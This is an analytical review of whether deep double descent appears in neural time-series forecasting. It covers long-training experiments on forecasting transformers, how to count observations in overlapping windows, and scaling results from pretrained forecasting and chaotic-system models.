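In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023), Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues retrained three transformers designed for long forecasts: FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer. They allowed up to 1,000 epochs and, in most runs, effectively switched off early stopping. The original experiments ran for at most 10 epochs and stopped after 3 without improvement.

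The experiments used nine public datasets covering electricity use, exchange rates, road traffic, weather, influenza-like illness and four sets of measurements from electrical transformers. The models predicted 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead, or 24 to 60 for the illness data.

Autoformer's validation loss on exchange rates fell, rose from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100, then dropped below its earlier minimum. Informer's loss on the illness data also fell, rose and fell again. On road traffic, Informer was still overfitting when training ended at epoch 1,000.

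Assandri and colleagues claimed new best results for transformers on 50 of 72 benchmarks, counting two error measures for each combination of dataset and horizon. The gains look smaller when each model is compared with its own earlier results. The table shows how many of the 36 combinations had lower or higher mean squared test error after longer training.

| Model | Lower error | Same error | Higher error |
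|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 23 | 1 | 12 |
| Autoformer | 19 | 1 | 16 |
| Informer | 17 | 0 | 19 |

Longer training usually helped FEDformer, but not Informer. Autoformer's error on exchange rates 336 days ahead more than doubled, from 0.509 to 1.08.

Even the gains may not be due to double descent, although the paper labels all the long runs that way. A model that was still improving at epoch 10 would benefit from more training even if its error never rose.

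Assandri and colleagues also held the learning rate constant after the fifth epoch, whereas the original schedules reduced it every epoch. If the rate halved every epoch, for example, all the epochs after the fifth would together change the weights about as much as one more epoch at the fifth epoch's rate. Longer training would then achieve little without the new schedule, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

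They did not vary model size, so their results are evidence only about epoch-wise double descent. The published curves show validation loss but not training error, so we can't tell whether the networks came close to fitting the training data exactly. Epoch-wise double descent may not require such a close fit, since Stephenson and Lee attribute it to noise and slowly learned features.

### Counting the observations in one series

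A forecasting network usually trains on sliding windows, each containing a stretch of history and the values that follow it. Each window starts one step after the previous one, so the windows overlap and it is hard to say how many observations the network has to fit.

For example, suppose the training part of one variable from ETTh1, an hourly record from an electrical transformer, has 8,545 values, the size listed by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*. Each window covers 288 hours, with 96 hours of history and a 192-hour forecast.

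| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Targets in all windows | 1,585,536 |
| Distinct target values | 8,449 |
| Overlapping windows | 8,258 |
| Windows that fit without overlap | 29 |

By Belkin and colleagues' rule, a network that outputs all 192 values at once would need about 1.6 million parameters to fit these windows exactly. But most of the target values are repeats, so a recursive model would also reproduce every window if its one-step predictions of the 8,449 distinct values were exact. By the same rule, its threshold would be about 8,449 parameters. So the threshold for the same data can differ by a factor of nearly 200, depending on how the model produces its forecasts.

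The windows are also dependent, because neighboring windows share 287 of their 288 hours. An exact fit must still match every window, but the windows contain much less information about new inputs than the same number of independent examples would. Shi and colleagues estimate that the effective number of independent samples is proportional to the number of windows divided by the length of the history. In this example, that ratio is only 86.

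This ratio separates two regimes in their theory. With enough data, the model averages out noise, and a larger model is more sensitive to the noise that remains. With too little data, the model memorizes individual samples, and its size no longer matters. The theory therefore allows error to rise with model size and then level off, but it doesn't predict a second fall.

The test period can also differ from the training period. Shi and colleagues trained a linear model four times, each time on a tenth of the weather data from a different position in the record. The average test error was always between 0.221 and 0.223, so the choice of period hardly mattered. It may matter more for exchange rates, which can drift much further.

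Short validation periods make the problem worse. For daily exchange rates, Shi and colleagues list a validation size of 665, enough for only about two non-overlapping 336-day forecasts. At long horizons, a rise and fall in validation loss on these data may reflect events in that short period rather than a change in average error on new data.

Shi and colleagues also varied the width of several networks. Error usually fell smoothly toward a limit as width increased, but a convolutional network called ModernTCN overfitted one of the transformer datasets when it became too wide. They report no second fall in error, but they stopped training early, which may have removed any peak.

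### Pretrained forecasting models

Larger experiments use time-series foundation models, which train on many series and then forecast new ones without retraining. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 17 billion time points. Test loss fell roughly as a power of the parameter count, both on held-out data from the training sources and on new datasets. They reported each model's lowest loss, so their results would not show a rise in loss late in training. *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024) likewise used the weights with the lowest test loss to compare forecasts across model sizes.

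In the largest recent experiment with a single training recipe, *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters on 3.4 to 5.0 trillion data points. On GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, the average rank improved from 26.8 for the 22-million-parameter model to 20.3 for the largest. The exception was TIME, a newer benchmark, where the 313-million-parameter model ranked slightly ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model. These ranks compare models with one another, so they don't show how much the error fell.

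Khwaja and colleagues also tested much longer forecasts of signals made from three sine waves. The models forecast in blocks, feeding the median prediction for each block back in as input. The smallest model soon lost the pattern, while the two largest kept it for 8,192 steps. This suggests that size can help when a model uses its own predictions as input, but the signals were artificial and perfectly regular.

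Other models have not improved with size. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) compared versions with 11.4, 87.1 and 305 million parameters on GIFT-Eval. Their errors, scaled by those of a simple seasonal forecast, were 0.728, 0.732 and 0.743. This 2 percent increase could be the start of a peak, ordinary overfitting, or the result of training settings that suit the small model better.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested 21 released models on 23 forecasting tasks. Let R be the error relative to a simple seasonal forecast, N the number of parameters in millions, L the length of the history and H the forecast horizon. Their fitted formula is

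log R = 0.966 + 0.043 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.0018 log N log L + 0.022 (log L)².

According to this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has only about 2.9 percent lower error with 1,024 steps of history and 3.5 percent with 4,096. The formula's predictions are off by about 10 percent on average, but when Dai and colleagues left the five Toto models out of the fit, it predicted the average trend across them to within 1.5 percent. Like the Chinchilla formula, it cannot represent a peak in error.

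### Chaotic systems and epidemics

Simulations can supply unlimited training data. In *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series*, Takemoto (2025) trained transformers with 0.1, 1 and 10 million parameters to predict the Lorenz equations one step ahead. Each training run used 10 billion newly generated samples. Takemoto made the task harder by lengthening the prediction step, up to 1,000 integration steps. Longer prediction steps required exponentially more samples to reach a given accuracy, and larger models did not bring a gain comparable to that from more samples.

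*Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained a model on about 20,000 chaotic systems and tested it on 9,300 others. The model predicts 128 steps at once and feeds its forecasts back in as input to predict further ahead. At 128 steps, the median percentage error was 26.2 for a model with 42 million parameters and 20.6 for one with 72 million. At 512 steps, the errors were 43.5 and 39.9. The larger model also trained for twice as many iterations on a larger and more varied dataset, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone.

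Lai and colleagues found that error fell as the number of training systems grew, even when the total number of time points was fixed. *ChaosNexus* (2025) confirmed this and found that more trajectories from the same systems hardly helped. Counting time points can therefore greatly overstate how much new information a training set contains. In the same experiments, performance improved steadily with parameter count.

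A study of simulated epidemics, *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025), found that test error fell in proportion to N^(−0.085), where N is the number of parameters. This relationship implies that error fell by about 19 percent between the smallest model, with about 0.6 million parameters, and the largest, with 7.4 million.

### Longer training, larger models and double descent

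These studies are relevant to three different claims: that longer training helps, that larger models help, and that error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. Only the third is double descent. The table shows the evidence for the first two.

| Study | Parameters | Longer training helps | Larger models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assandri and colleagues | Fixed for each model | Sometimes | Not tested |
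| Shi and colleagues | Several widths | Not tested | Usually |
| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 to 100 million | Not tested separately | Yes |
| Khwaja and colleagues | 4 million to 2.5 billion | Yes, for the three largest | Yes, with one exception |
| *Moirai 2.0* | 11 to 305 million | Not tested | No |
| Dai and colleagues | 21 released models | Not tested | Yes, slightly |
| Takemoto | 0.1 to 10 million | Yes, on new samples | No |
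| Lai and colleagues | 21 to 72 million | Not tested separately | Unclear |
| Epidemic forecasters | 0.6 to 7.4 million | Yes, with more samples | Yes |

*Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* and *ChaosNexus* also support the claim that larger models forecast better. Only Assandri and colleagues report that test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, and they report this only over training time.

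Most of the size comparisons could not have shown a second descent because the models were too small for their data. The largest Toto model trained on about 2,000 data points per parameter, Takemoto's largest on 1,000 samples per parameter, and the largest in the sweep by Yao and colleagues on about 170 time points per parameter. A steady fall in error under these conditions is most likely the first descent.

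Lai and colleagues' models may have been closer to the threshold. If each of the 20,000 systems supplied one trajectory of 4,096 steps in three variables, the training set would contain about 250 million values, or 12 per parameter for the smallest model. However, Lai and colleagues also randomly transformed the trajectories during training, which makes an exact fit harder.

One experiment does cross the interpolation threshold, if we simply count parameters against time points. Yao and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and more time points. The smallest subset has 100 parameters per time point, while the full dataset has 17 time points per parameter. Test loss followed a smooth power law as the data grew, and they reported no peak.

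This is weak evidence that no peak exists. The subsets differ in size by a factor of ten, so a narrow peak could lie between them. Yao and colleagues also averaged the test results over all of training, which mixes early results with any later overfitting. Their models output a probability distribution and train on its negative log-likelihood. This loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident about the training targets, so it doesn't reach zero at an exact fit. The parameter count alone is also not enough to tell whether the models fitted their data.
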